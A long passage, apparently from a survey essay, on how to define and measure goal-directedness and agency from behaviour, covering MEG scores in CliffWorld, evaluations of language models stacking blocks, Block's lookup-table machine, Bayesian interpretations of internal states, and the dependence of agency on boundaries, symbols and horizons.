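An observer who suspects that a system has a goal but does not know which one can compute MEG for every utility function in a class and take the highest score. If the class contains every function of whether the mouse gets the cheese, only three cases matter: preferring cheese, preferring no cheese and not caring. The score includes no penalty for the size of the class, so adding a utility function cannot lower it. In the mixture that Orseau and colleagues use, by contrast, each extra goal reduces the weight of the others.

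MacDermott and colleagues prove that an observer does not need to look far ahead to detect a distant goal. If an agent's actions can affect next week's outcome only through tomorrow's state, its score for tomorrow's state is at least as high as its score for next week's outcome.

They tested both versions in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right without entering the cliff along the top row. With probability 0.3, wind pushes it one square further up than intended. The goal square gives a reward of 10, each cliff square −10 and every other square −1. In one experiment they enlarged the goal to as many as four squares, and in another they made the policy increasingly random. They searched for the unknown utility with a neural network that assigns a utility to each square.

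| Policy | MEG for the actual reward | MEG for the best utility found |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, 1 goal square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Optimal, 2 goal squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| Optimal, 3 goal squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| Optimal, 4 goal squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |
| ε-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| ε-greedy, ε = 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| ε-greedy, ε = 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

A larger goal is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence of trying, although the score rises slightly from three squares to four. The other column stays high because the optimal policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts the policy better than the actual reward does. For a single goal square, the network's score of 34.3 is below the actual reward's 37.8. A search over all utilities of squares should never do worse than the actual reward, so the network's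 score is only a lower bound on the best score.

The drop from 37.8 to 2.4 is surprisingly steep, given that the policy becomes only slightly random. This is probably because an ε-greedy policy acts randomly at a constant rate, so it makes mistakes beside the cliff that a noisily rational agent would almost never make. The policy set therefore contains no good model of the ε-greedy policy.

The score also depends on which parts of the environment the policy leads to. Two policies that differ only in their first action can lead to different parts and so get very different scores. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that a low score means a lack of evidence for goal-directedness rather than evidence against it.

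### Separating effort from ability in language models

A system can also score badly because it lacks the ability to do better. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore define goal-directedness as the propensity to use one's available resources and capabilities for a given goal. They measure it as

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance at full ability − random performance).

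A score of 1 means that the system does as well as its abilities allow, even if it does not solve the task perfectly.

In one study, language models had three, four or five simulated blocks to stack, each between 5 and 10 cm high. One task was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The model could measure any block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the block's height. Averaging nine measurements of a 9 cm block would reduce the typical error from 0.9 cm to 0.3 cm.

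To estimate each model's full ability, Everitt and colleagues first asked it only to determine a block's height and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that makes errors of the same size and stacks the two blocks that seem tallest. With four blocks, a random pair is 15 cm high on average and the tallest pair 17 cm. If the simulated builder averaged 16.8 cm and the model itself 16.35 cm, the model would score (16.35 − 15)/(16.8 − 15) = 0.75.

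The goal in other tasks was two towers of nearly equal height. In some of these, the models also had to build the towers while 20 per cent of their actions were replaced by random ones and irrelevant Wikipedia text sometimes interrupted them. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. They did 30 runs for each task and number of blocks, and 10,000 simulations for each comparison.

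Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and the uncertainty was too large to tell whether they fell short. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then continued the task without taking them.

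The models ranked roughly the same across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something stable about a model. This ranking differed from the ranking by performance. GPT-4 and GPT-4o built specified towers almost perfectly when that was the only task, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan, so their scores were lower. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its performance, but the performance still fell far short of the model's estimated ability.

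Conversation length does not fully explain the decline. Language models often do worse as the text they must process grows, so Everitt and colleagues tested for this by leading the Gemini models through the subtasks one by one within a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the combined task.

To replace performance with ability, Everitt and colleagues assume that short tasks require less goal-directedness than long ones. If a model also gives less than full effort on the subtasks, the estimate of its full ability is too low and its score is too high. The score also covers only commitment to the goal in the prompt. A model whose training rewarded short answers might stop measuring because it is pursuing brevity.

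### Can goal-directedness be measured objectively?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that it cannot. They begin with variations on the mouse example. If the grid contains no cheese, every strategy is equally good, so wandering at random looks the same as searching for cheese. They conclude that the definition is too permissive, because under it any agent is goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence. But as they acknowledge in a footnote, MEG gives every policy a score of zero in this case, which means there is no evidence of a goal.

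A measure based on actual outcomes still gives a mouse no credit for thoroughly searching an empty grid, which is the same problem as the missing key. The teleo-environments of McGregor and colleagues could handle this case, but they would also give the observer more ways to fit any behaviour.

Rajcic and Søgaard next replace the mouse with a stone, which cannot move, and then the cheese with a black hole, which swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. They accept that the stone may pose no problem for MEG, but say the black hole's score depends on how we formalise the situation. If utility depends only on ending up in the hole, all policies have the same utility and the score is zero. If utility also depends on the route, the score can be positive, because it then measures how well a different goal explains the mouse's behaviour.

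Their objection about granularity is harder to answer. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. It might want to eat the cheese now or only to secure it. Cream cheese might satisfy it, or legal ownership of the cheese. Each added condition defines a slightly different goal, and all of these goals predict the same movements in the original corridor.

Experiments can settle some of these questions, but never all of them. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, to reach a goal square in grids of various sizes. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, did not significantly change the model's behaviour, so it was not simply drawn to a particular corner or direction. They then added a key that opened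 nothing. The model picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves went towards it. Reaching the square therefore explained most of the behaviour, and an attraction to keys explained part of the rest.

Rajcic and Søgaard also put two mice in the grid. If they compete for the cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, which depends on what the other expects of it. Calculating the best strategies quickly becomes infeasible, which is a serious obstacle to modelling both mice as reasoning about each other. It matters less for scoring one mouse, because the observer can treat the other as part of the environment and keep its policy fixed. The score then holds only against that opponent's policy.

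They argue that looking inside the system does not avoid these problems, because the same goal can take many internal forms. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple tasks, and trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They concede that the failure may be due to the type of classifier, so the test does not rule out other methods.

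Rajcic and Søgaard's most general argument concerns the appeal to Dennett. If successful prediction justifies attributing a goal, several different attributions can be equally valid, and a measurement shows how well a system fits a modelling framework rather than a property of the system alone. They add that anyone who looks for intentional behaviour with such a measure will find some.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) replies that the measure makes the interpretation explicit and relative to candidate goals. The mouse that finds the cheese four times in five scores 0.19 with respect to cheese, whoever does the calculation, and the one that always goes left scores zero. So an observer who looks for goals will not find them everywhere, provided they name the candidates first. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity, which some philosophers consider useful fictions and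 others consider real. People who calculate an object's centre of gravity get the same answer whichever view they take. Unlike an object, which has only one centre of gravity, a policy has a score for every candidate goal.

Rajcic and Søgaard do not object to using such measures as practical tools, as long as researchers state their assumptions prominently and restrict the measures to suitable settings. *The Veto Variable* accepts that a high score shows only that behaviour is close to maximising some objective, not that the objective is the agent's own. In CliffWorld, for example, the policy computed to be optimal for a reward with four goal squares scored 18.9 for that reward and 35.4 for a different utility function, so the goal that best predicts a policy can differ from the goal that produced it.

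## Systems that behave alike but work differently inside

Many different machines can produce the same policy. A realisation of a policy is any machine whose internal states and rules give exactly the policy's action probabilities. A clerk who looks up each reply in a printed table could realise the heater's policy, and so could a metal strip that bends in the cold and closes a switch. An observer who has only the policy can't tell which of the two is producing it, but can often work out how much memory the machine needs.

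### How much a machine has to remember

Put two histories in the same group if the policy gives the same probabilities for all later actions after both, whatever happens next. In symbols, h and h′ belong together if

P(a | h k) = P(a | h′ k)

for every action a and every continuation k, including the empty one. These groups are the policy's memory states.

In the two-step heater, "off, cold" and "heat, cold" form one group because the controller heats after both. "Off, warm" and "heat, warm" form a second group, and the empty history is a third because two actions still follow it. If the heater runs forever, the empty history joins the warm group, which leaves the two patterns of behaviour found earlier. So a ten-step heater with 349,525 rows needs only two memory states, plus something outside it to end the interaction.

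Comparing only the next action would merge histories that can lead to different actions later. Suppose a controller heats only after two cold readings in a row. It stays off after a warm reading and after a single cold one, but another cold reading would make it heat only in the second case. It therefore needs three memory states. A controller that responds to the reading from ten steps back has to store all of the last ten readings, which takes 2^10 = 1,024 memory states, though ten one-bit cells can hold the readings.

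Random behaviour can require less memory than consistent behaviour. A heating controller that tosses a coin at every step to decide whether to heat needs one memory state. A controller that tosses once and repeats the result forever needs three: not yet tossed, heating and staying off.

If a machine's internal state depends only on its history, it needs at least one state for each group. Otherwise two histories from different groups would leave it in the same state, and it would respond identically from then on, which contradicts the policy. One state per group is also enough, because two histories in the same group remain in the same group when we add the same action and observation to both.

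In *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes*, Barnett and Crutchfield (2014) develop this idea for systems that have been running indefinitely and turn one random sequence into another. They call the groups causal states and the resulting machine an ε-transducer. The machine is unifilar, meaning that its current state and the latest input and output together determine its next state. They prove that the ε-transducer is the unique smallest unifilar machine that predicts the system's outputs as well as can be done from the system's whole past.

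The behavior of a device with a small memory can still depend on the distant past. In one example, a device copies its input if it has received an even number of 1s since the last 0, and otherwise outputs 0 or 1 at random. It needs only two states, even and odd. But an observer who sees a long run of 1s going in and coming out can't tell which state the device is in without finding where the run began.

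A machine's surroundings also affect how much of its memory it uses. Barnett and Crutchfield measure this by the entropy of the states, the average number of bits needed to record the machine's state. A heater with two states uses one bit if half its readings are cold, 0.47 bits if a tenth are, and none if the room is always warm.

### A machine that is simpler than its own record

The argument for one state per group fails if a machine's internal state changes at random in ways its outputs don't reveal. Barnett and Crutchfield give a two-state example in which the machine either copies its input or flips it. A heater with a faulty relay could work the same way. While the relay is tight, the heater responds correctly, heating after cold and staying off after warm. After each response in this state, the relay comes loose with probability 1/2. While the relay is loose, the heater is equally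 likely to respond correctly, which leaves the relay loose, or to do the opposite, which knocks it tight again.

After a wrong response, the observer knows that the relay is now tight. Each correct response after that makes it more likely that the relay is loose. After n correct responses in a row, the probability that it is loose is n/(n + 1), so the next response is wrong with probability n/(2n + 2).

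| Correct responses since the last wrong one | Probability that the relay is loose | Probability that the next response is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 3/8 |
| 9 | 9/10 | 9/20 |

Every count gives a different probability, so every count is a separate group, and a heater that runs forever has infinitely many groups. The relay itself is always either tight or loose. An observer needs 2.71 bits on average to keep track of the memory states, while the relay's own state takes one bit. The groups describe what an observer must remember to predict the heater as well as possible, but the heater itself can run with less memory.

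### What the memory states leave out

A machine may also have more states than its policy needs. Suppose a second heater follows the same rule as the two-state one but also keeps a tally, adding 1 for each cold reading and subtracting 1 for each warm one. If the tally never affects what the heater does, the two heaters have the same policy, and grouping the second heater's histories merges states that differ only in their tally.

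Memory states also do not show how a machine computes its responses. One controller could run the whole backward recursion before each action, while another could look up answers that its designer computed once and stored. Both would have the same policy, but they could use very different amounts of time and energy.

Ortega tries to connect a device's energy use to probabilities. He describes a device that stores information by using a piston to confine a molecule to part of a box. Confining it to a fraction p of the volume fixes −log₂ p bits, so halving the volume fixes one bit. The work the piston does is proportional to the number of bits. A coin, a door or a train facing north or south could also store a bit, but turning a train round takes far more work than confining a molecule. In any of these devices, an action to which the policy gives probability 0.8 corresponds to 0.32 bits, and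 one with probability 0.2 corresponds to 2.32 bits. The policy doesn't determine the energy per bit, which depends on the device.

Ortega goes further and suggests that we can think of an agent's behaviour as reflecting the resources its actions take. He argues that animals more often do what takes them less effort, which is why palaeontologists can infer habits from fossils. But palaeontologists infer behaviour from the body, and the reverse inference is much weaker, because an engineer can build a heater that uses a furnace nine times in ten even though it is expensive to run.

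A machine can trade time for hardware only up to a limit. Suppose it passes its data through the same circuit T times, storing intermediate results between passes. T copies of the circuit joined in sequence would compute the same function, so together they must contain at least as many logic gates as the function requires. If a function needs a million gates, a circuit of 1,000 gates must run at least 1,000 times. The policy determines which function the machine has to compute, and hence this limit, but not whether the machine is large and fast or small and slow. Ortega also proposes treating the product of time and memory as a quantity of information, but he marks this wider proposal as speculative.

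### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued for psychologism, which he defines as the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal information processing that produces it. According to this doctrine, two systems could have the same policy, behaving alike both on the inputs they received and on any others they might have received, and yet only one of them might be intelligent.

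Block's example is a machine that holds a typed conversation of limited length, such as an hour. A keyboard has finitely many keys and people type at a limited speed, so only finitely many conversations are possible. The programmers store all those in which the machine's side makes sense. When a judge types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with that line and types the next line from it. Each time the judge replies, it finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and does the same. It replies as sensibly as a person would, but Block considers it no more intelligent than a toaster, because its programmers did all the thinking.

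The machine is a policy written out in full as a table, so the argument needs finite alphabets and a limit on the length of conversations. No finite table covers conversations of every length, and if the input were a continuously varying sound, even the first reply could need infinitely many rows. The limit on length is a fairly mild assumption, since a human life contains only a limited amount of conversation and the programmers could set the limit higher than that.

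Nobody could build such a table, because 100 keys and 10,000 keystrokes allow 10^20,000 possible sequences, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Block answers this objection by saying that his claim is about the concept of intelligence, so the machine only has to be logically possible. If "intelligent" simply meant "able to respond sensibly to whatever is said", the machine would be intelligent by definition, however impractical it was.

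This is a good answer to anyone who defines intelligence as a capacity for certain behaviour, but it has less force against someone who uses behaviour as evidence of it. If any machine that fits in the universe must do something much cleverer than look up whole conversations, then an hour of sensible replies is strong evidence of clever processing. The example also relies on scale, since a two-step heater with a five-row table is easy to build and seems no less intelligent than one that applies the rule "heat after cold".

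*Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005) accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes. On this view, the machine resembles a suitor reciting love poetry that a friend is whispering to him. The comparison is apt, but it depends on a wide sense of "behaviour" that includes where the words came from. A policy leaves out their origin because the programmers supplied the words before the first exchange.

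Everyday descriptions of behaviour often include causes of this kind. In Block's later essay *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, the same movements might be a throw if they have one mental cause, and a dance to shake off ants if they have another. Someone who says that intelligence lies in behaviour may therefore have already assumed something about the mind. Describing behaviour in uninterpreted symbols avoids that assumption, but it also removes the difference between the poet and the suitor.

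### Does the argument carry over to goals?

One can accept Block's conclusion about intelligence and still define goals by behaviour. The best argument for doing so assumes that we ask whether a system has a goal in order to predict whether it is safe or how well it will perform. Both depend only on what the system does. If having a goal also depended on internal structure, two systems could be equally safe and capable even though only one had a goal, and the concept would no longer help us make these predictions.

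This argument works only for people who want predictions and know the whole policy. In practice, they see a sample of behaviour and have to guess the rest, and knowing the mechanism can make the guess much better. They may also need to think about mechanisms to decide which behaviour counts as pursuing a goal. People use the concept of a goal for more than prediction. For example, someone who wants to help another person needs to know what that person wants, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that even a complete policy does not determine this.

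*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* therefore considers a mechanistic notion alongside the behavioural one, concerning how an agent represents and uses its goal. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) proposes intervening on a system to test whether it has a mechanism that stores and stabilises information about a goal or only appears to have a goal. Both approaches require a way to determine what an internal state represents.

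### Reading beliefs from internal states

In 2021, Virgo, Biehl and McGregor proposed a condition for treating a machine's internal states as beliefs. An observer chooses a hidden variable, such as whether a building is draughty, and a model of how that variable changes and affects the machine's inputs. The observer also assigns each internal state a probability distribution over the hidden variable. The model and distributions form a consistent Bayesian interpretation if, whenever an input moves the machine to a new state, that state's distribution is the one Bayes' rule gives.

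Their machine only receives inputs. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo let it act as well. Let b_m(x) be the probability that state m assigns to the value x of the hidden variable, and let K(x′, o | x, a) be the model's probability that the variable changes to x′ and the machine observes o, given x and the action a. If the machine takes action a in state m, receives o and moves to state n, consistency requires

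b_n(x′) ∝ Σ_x b_m(x) × K(x′, o | x, a).

We can compare the two-state heater with the one that keeps a tally. Suppose that in the observer's model, a cold reading has probability 2/3 in a draughty building and 1/3 in a sound one, whatever the heater does. Each cold reading then doubles the odds that the building is draughty, and each warm one halves them. If the odds start at 1 to 1, the tally heater has a consistent interpretation in which a tally of n stands for odds of 2^n to 1. After five cold readings and two warm ones, the tally is 3, which stands for odds of 8 to 1 that the building is draughty.

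The two-state heater can't have this belief. A second cold reading in a row should double the odds, but it leaves the heater in the same state. That state would have to stand for both the old odds and the doubled odds, which is possible only if the heater is already certain one way or the other. The two heaters have the same policy, but only one can count as learning about the building.

The heater never acts on its tally, which could be a reason to deny that the tally is a belief. A further condition from Biehl and Virgo doesn't exclude it, though. Under this condition, a system can be interpreted as solving a decision problem if it has consistent beliefs about the problem's hidden state and its actions earn the highest expected reward given those beliefs. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem of this kind, in which the agent gets only indirect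 information about the state.) The tally heater can meet this condition because, if the attributed reward is 1 for each action that matches the thermostat's rule, its actions are optimal whatever it believes about draughts. The condition ensures that the actions fit the beliefs, but it allows some beliefs to have no effect on the actions.

A machine can also have more than one consistent interpretation. The two-state heater could be certain that the room is warm after a warm reading and cold after a cold one, or certain of the reverse if the observer models the sensor as wired backwards. Every machine even has a consistent interpretation in which its beliefs never change, because the observer can choose a hidden variable that never changes and has no effect on the inputs.

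Consistency depends only on the machine, so a consistent belief can be false. Biehl and Virgo contrast this with the original work on the free energy principle, which also treats a system's internal states as beliefs. In that work, the model comes from the real environment, so the two can't differ. In Biehl and Virgo's framework, even a machine with no outputs can have an interpretation in which its states influence the hidden variable, although these "actions" exist only in the interpretation.

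Their condition is also strict because it requires exact Bayesian updating. If the tally heater's counter cannot go above 10, the interpretation fails, because a cold reading at 10 should double the odds but leaves the counter unchanged. Real systems have limited memory and reason approximately, so many that we would like to describe as having beliefs would not meet the condition. Biehl and Virgo make these assumptions to allow a precise definition, and do not claim that they are realistic for living organisms.

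In their 2025 papers, Virgo and McGregor, with timorl, went back to describing systems purely from the outside. The two heaters are the same transducer, so any teleo-environment that fits one also fits the other. McGregor and colleagues present mechanisms and goals and beliefs as two kinds of explanation for the same behaviour, not as rival hypotheses. They compare transducers to causal states, since each transducer represents everything the system may still do. An observer who starts from behaviour doesn't need to know the mechanism, but can't tell a heater that keeps a record from one that doesn't.

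### The form in which a goal is held

Two systems that pursue the same goal can represent it differently. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) describe this using the distinction in linguistics between form and meaning. "Rex chased the cat" and "The cat was chased by Rex" have the same meaning but different grammatical forms. Abel and Ho suggest that the meaning of a goal could similarly be a preference ordering over policies, while its form is how the agent represents that ordering.

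Potential shaping changes the form of a goal without changing which behaviour is best. A runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours might reward herself each day for running faster than the day before. Unless she also penalises herself for slowing down, she could collect the most rewards by alternately slowing down and speeding up.

The way a goal is expressed can make planning easier or harder. Abel and Ho point out that "eat out less" and "cook at home more" recommend much the same behaviour, but it is easier to start planning from the second, because one can think of a dish to cook more easily than of all the restaurants to avoid. Beliefs that lead to the same behaviour can also make planning easier or harder. A driver who leaves cycle paths out of her mental map will choose the same route as one who includes them, but has less to think about.

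Some forms can't express every goal. Suppose a heater acts twice and we only want both actions to be the same. If we reward each action separately, "heat, heat" and "off, off" must each earn more than "heat, off" and "off, heat". This is impossible because the rewards for the first pair of sequences add up to the same total as those for the second pair. A utility function over complete histories can express the goal. Abel and Ho discuss a theorem by Abel and colleagues that shows a similar limit for rewards that depend only on the latest state.

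Goals can also combine in ways that policies can't. In an example from Abel and Ho, a rat wants a big cheese and a small blue one in one situation, and the big cheese and a small pink one in another. It has a good path for each. Averaging the two paths might send it straight to the big cheese, missing both small ones. If the rat instead combines the goals and then plans a path, it collects all three.

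The most important case is when a system has to combine a goal with new knowledge. Psychologists use such cases to distinguish goals from habits. They train a rat to find water in a maze and then move the water. If the rat soon stops going to the old place, they take this as evidence that it represents a goal, while a rat that keeps going there is following a habit.

A policy can express this difference if the history includes what the rat learns about the water. The two rats respond identically to every history from training, but differently to histories in which the water has moved. The policy can't express how the successful rat does this. The rat may combine its goal with the new fact, or it may have a separate stored response for each thing it could learn, like Block's machine. With 20 facts that might each be true or false, the second method needs about a million stored responses for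 every situation, while the first needs only the goal and the 20 facts.

An engineer could reveal the difference by editing the machine's memory. Suppose two heaters have the same policy, but one plans from a stored goal and stored probabilities, and the other looks up its responses in a stored table. The engineer learns that heating a cold room now works only half the time, and she changes that probability in the first heater. If that heater has the goal from the earlier examples, it now stays off because heating is no longer worth the fuel. The second heater has no entry for the probability, so she would have to work out the new response herself and write it into the table. Neither result can be predicted from the shared policy, because the policy covers responses to observations, and a memory edit is not an observation.

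## Choices the description depends on: boundary, symbols, horizon and data

If an engineer added memory edits to the list of inputs, each edit would count as an observation. A policy would then need rows for what happens after each edit, and the two heaters that shared a policy would have different ones. Before filling in the table, someone has to make decisions like this about where the agent ends, which symbols to record and how many steps to count. Anyone who builds the table from observations also has to decide when the record is complete enough.

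### Where the agent ends

So far the agent has been the controller alone, with the thermometer's readings as its inputs and the signals to a heating unit as its outputs. Suppose the thermometer is wrong one time in ten, and the unit fails to respond to a signal to heat one time in five. The next table shows the probability of heat at the second step for three boundaries.

| What counts as the agent | Input | Output | Heat after cold | Heat after warm |
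|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | Reading | Signal | 1 | 0 |
| Controller and thermometer | Air temperature | Signal | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Controller, thermometer and heating unit | Air temperature | Warm air | 0.72 | 0.08 |

All three rows describe the same equipment. The controller alone is deterministic, so by the theorem of McGregor and colleagues, its policy is the only optimal one in some teleo-environment. The two larger agents act at random, so their policies are not uniquely optimal in any teleo-environment. Moving the boundary can also distinguish controllers that looked the same. The controller miswired to a cooling unit had the same table as a correctly wired one, but if the unit is part of the agent, the correctly wired agent warms a cold room and the miswired one cools it.

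In *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, Jiang (2019) studies the same problem in machine learning. If a game-playing program shrinks the screen image before using it, we can treat the shrinking as part of the program or as part of the game. Jiang points out that the expected return of a fixed policy does not depend on this choice, but the optimal policy and its expected return do.

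For example, whether the heater with the faulty thermometer (but a reliable heating unit) is optimal depends on whether we count the thermometer as part of the agent. If the earlier utility and probabilities apply to the room's real temperature, and warm and cold are equally likely after the first step, this heater has an expected utility of 0.755 under either boundary. If the thermometer is outside the agent, no policy can do better with such readings, so the heater is optimal. If it is inside, the agent's input is the real temperature, and a policy that always responded correctly to it would get 0.775.

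### Does agency depend on a frame of reference?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that even whether a system is an agent depends on choices like these. They start from an account on which an agent must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its outputs to its inputs to pursue that goal. To judge whether a system meets these conditions, an observer has to choose a boundary, a set of causal variables, a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful, and a class of changes that count as adapting. They call these four choices together a reference frame and describe the choice of frame as arbitrary. The principle about goals is needed because we could otherwise say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal definition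 and proof to later work.

The argument about the boundary is strong, as the heater's three policies show. Abel and colleagues cite a proposition by Jiang that is actually about assumptions nobody can verify from a finite sample, but his list of boundary-dependent quantities does support their argument. Their argument about adapting is weaker. They note that a policy's outputs change with its inputs, although the policy itself is a fixed function. Two observers who disagree about whether such a policy is adaptive may only be using the word differently, in which case defining it would settle the disagreement.

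The choice of causal variables matters more. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define an agent roughly as a system that would choose another policy if its actions had different effects on the world. If someone changes a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat carries on as before, so it is not an agent by this definition. But its designers would probably have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. MacDermott and colleagues point out that the test also depends on notation. It requires separate variables for the mechanisms that generate behaviour, and if we write essentially the same causal model without them, the test no longer finds an agent.

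*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* raises the related worry that, when a model describes agency from outside, the verdict may vary with the level of agency the observer assumes. This dependence doesn't make the choice of frame arbitrary. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but physicists can convert it from one frame to another. Likewise, anyone who knows the error rates of the thermometer and the heating unit can work out the second and third rows of the table from the first. The reverse is not always possible, because a controller that heated at random with probabilities 0.72 and 0.08, using perfect equipment, would give the same third row.

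An observer's purpose can also favour one frame. A technician replacing the thermometer needs the controller's policy, while a tenant who wants to know how warm the flat will be needs the policy of the whole system. Abel and colleagues do not settle which principles for choosing a frame are defensible, but they suggest that predictive or explanatory power could be one.

In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) study when a coarse model that treats several agents as one still faithfully represents the detailed causal model. In one common learning design, an "actor" chooses actions that a "critic" rates highly, and the critic tries to predict rewards accurately. Neither aims at the reward itself, but a faithful coarse model of the pair contains a single agent that does. Since every variable is trivially an agent for a constant utility, they call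 an agent non-trivial only if its policy varies with how the rest of the system works. They prove that making the description coarser cannot create non-trivial agency. Grouping parts can therefore change the goal we attribute, but it should not turn parts that never adapt into a whole that does.

### Which symbols to record

Suppose the thermometer has three readings, cold, cool and warm, and the controller heats only after cold. If an observer records both cold and cool as "cold", and 80 per cent of the readings recorded that way are really cold, the controller will seem to heat with probability 0.8 after "cold". The earlier explanations of that number were noisy rationality, occasional slips and an aim of heating after four cold readings in five. All three would be wrong here, because this controller always responds in the same way to the same reading.

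In a room where only half the recorded "cold" readings are really cold, the figure would be 0.5. The merged table therefore describes the room as well as the controller. An observer can discover the mistake by testing the controller in several rooms, since its policy should stay the same in all of them.

Recording more symbols can remove the randomness from a policy. If a controller decides by tossing a coin, its policy becomes deterministic when we count the coin as part of the environment and its result as an observation. Jiang discusses an extreme version in which including the state of the random number generator makes any learning problem deterministic.

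Jiang also gives an example in which merging situations changes what a theory can guarantee. An agent meets two equally common situations, and its only available action earns 1 in one of them and 0 in the other. For a learner that can't tell them apart, they are equivalent to a single situation where the action earns 1 half the time. The learner behaves identically under both descriptions and earns 0.5 on average, but a standard kind of analysis guarantees it 0.5 under the merged description and only −0.5 under the detailed one. The difference can also matter in practice, since he shows that demonstrations by an expert who makes finer distinctions than the learner can be completely useless to the learner.

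Merging outcomes can make different behaviours look alike. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) describes a choice as a matrix with a row for each thing an agent could do and a column for each state of the environment. Each cell gives the world that results. If two rows are identical, we can delete one without losing a real option. Suppose the heater's matrix has a row for each of its 32 two-step tables and a column for each deterministic room. Deleting duplicate rows leaves the 8 distinct behaviours. If the cells record only how much fuel the heater used, 7 rows remain, because heating only at the first step always uses as much fuel as heating only at the second.

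Some of an agent's effects have no symbol in the record. The planning heater may warm up as it calculates, while the heater that looks up its responses stays cool. If the electronics sit next to the thermometer, the planner could get more warm readings even though both heaters send the same signals. An environment described by Q(o | h a) cannot represent this, because the readings depend on something other than the recorded history. A record without times also leaves out how slowly an agent responds. We could add symbols for temperature and delay, but each addition makes the table larger, and effects that nobody thought to record would still be missing.

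### How many steps to count

A controller that follows the heater's rule for ten steps and then heats continuously has the same ten-step policy as an ordinary heater. No ten-step experiment can tell them apart, even if it covers every possible sequence of readings. The number of possible continuations grows quickly with the horizon. The heater's two-step policy can be extended deterministically to three steps in 16 ways and to four steps in 4,096.

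A distant goal may still affect an agent's early behavior if the agent has to prepare for it. MacDermott and colleagues relied on this when they showed that an observer can detect a goal for next week from its effect on what the agent does tomorrow. But a heater whose goal is a warm room at step 11 might need to turn on the heat only at step 11, so an observer would find no evidence of the goal in the first ten steps.

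The assumed horizon also affects which goals fit the behaviour an observer sees. Suppose the controller heats when the room is cold, gains 1 for every warm reading, and loses c each time it heats. Heating raises the chance of a warm reading from 0.4 to 0.9, so if this is the controller's last step, c can be at most 0.5.

If one more step follows, a warm reading now also makes a warm reading at that step more likely. When the price of heating, c, is above 0.5, the controller leaves the heat off at the last step, where the chance of warmth is 0.85 from a warm room and 0.4 from a cold one. A warm reading now is therefore worth 1 + (0.85 − 0.4) = 1.45, and heating is worthwhile at any price up to 0.5 × 1.45 = 0.725. An observer who saw the controller heat the room, but wrongly thought the interaction was about to end, would rule out a price of 0.6 even if that was the true one.

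Letting the interaction run forever avoids choosing a last step but requires other assumptions, commonly that later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, the rewards after step 100 make up at most 0.003 per cent of the largest possible total, so such a goal depends very little on them. Alexander and colleagues leave discounting to the environment, so they need to exclude environments where the total reward doesn't converge. McGregor and colleagues need no discount, because a probability of success can't exceed 1.

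Barnett and Crutchfield's causal states come from computational mechanics, where sequences extend infinitely into both the past and the future. There it makes sense to ask whether a process is stationary, meaning its statistics stay the same over time. McGregor and colleagues give every interaction a beginning and do not distinguish between stationary and non-stationary processes. Assuming that a heater always follows the same rule would exclude one that changes its rule at step 1,000, but no finite record could confirm the assumption.

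### From a record to a policy

McGregor and colleagues assume that their theorist knows how a system would respond to any sequence of inputs, over any number of trials, or at least has a model of how it would respond. A record of what the system has done contains much less. Suppose an observer records "off, cold, heat, warm" from the heater controller. The observer learns the opening action and the response to a cold first reading, but not the other three of the table's five rows. The next table counts the deterministic two-step policies that fit different records.

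| Record | Complete tables that fit | Distinct behaviours that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32 | 8 |
| "off, cold, heat, warm" | 8 | 2 |
| The same run a hundred times | 8 | 2 |
| That run and "off, warm, off, warm" | 4 | 1 |

If the controller may act at random, a single run rules out only policies that give zero probability to one of the recorded actions, so infinitely many policies still fit. Repeated runs help, but only for the histories that occur in them. A controller with a 10 per cent chance of staying off after a cold reading would have only about a 4 per cent chance of heating every time in 30 such runs. Those runs would give no evidence about its response to a warm reading.

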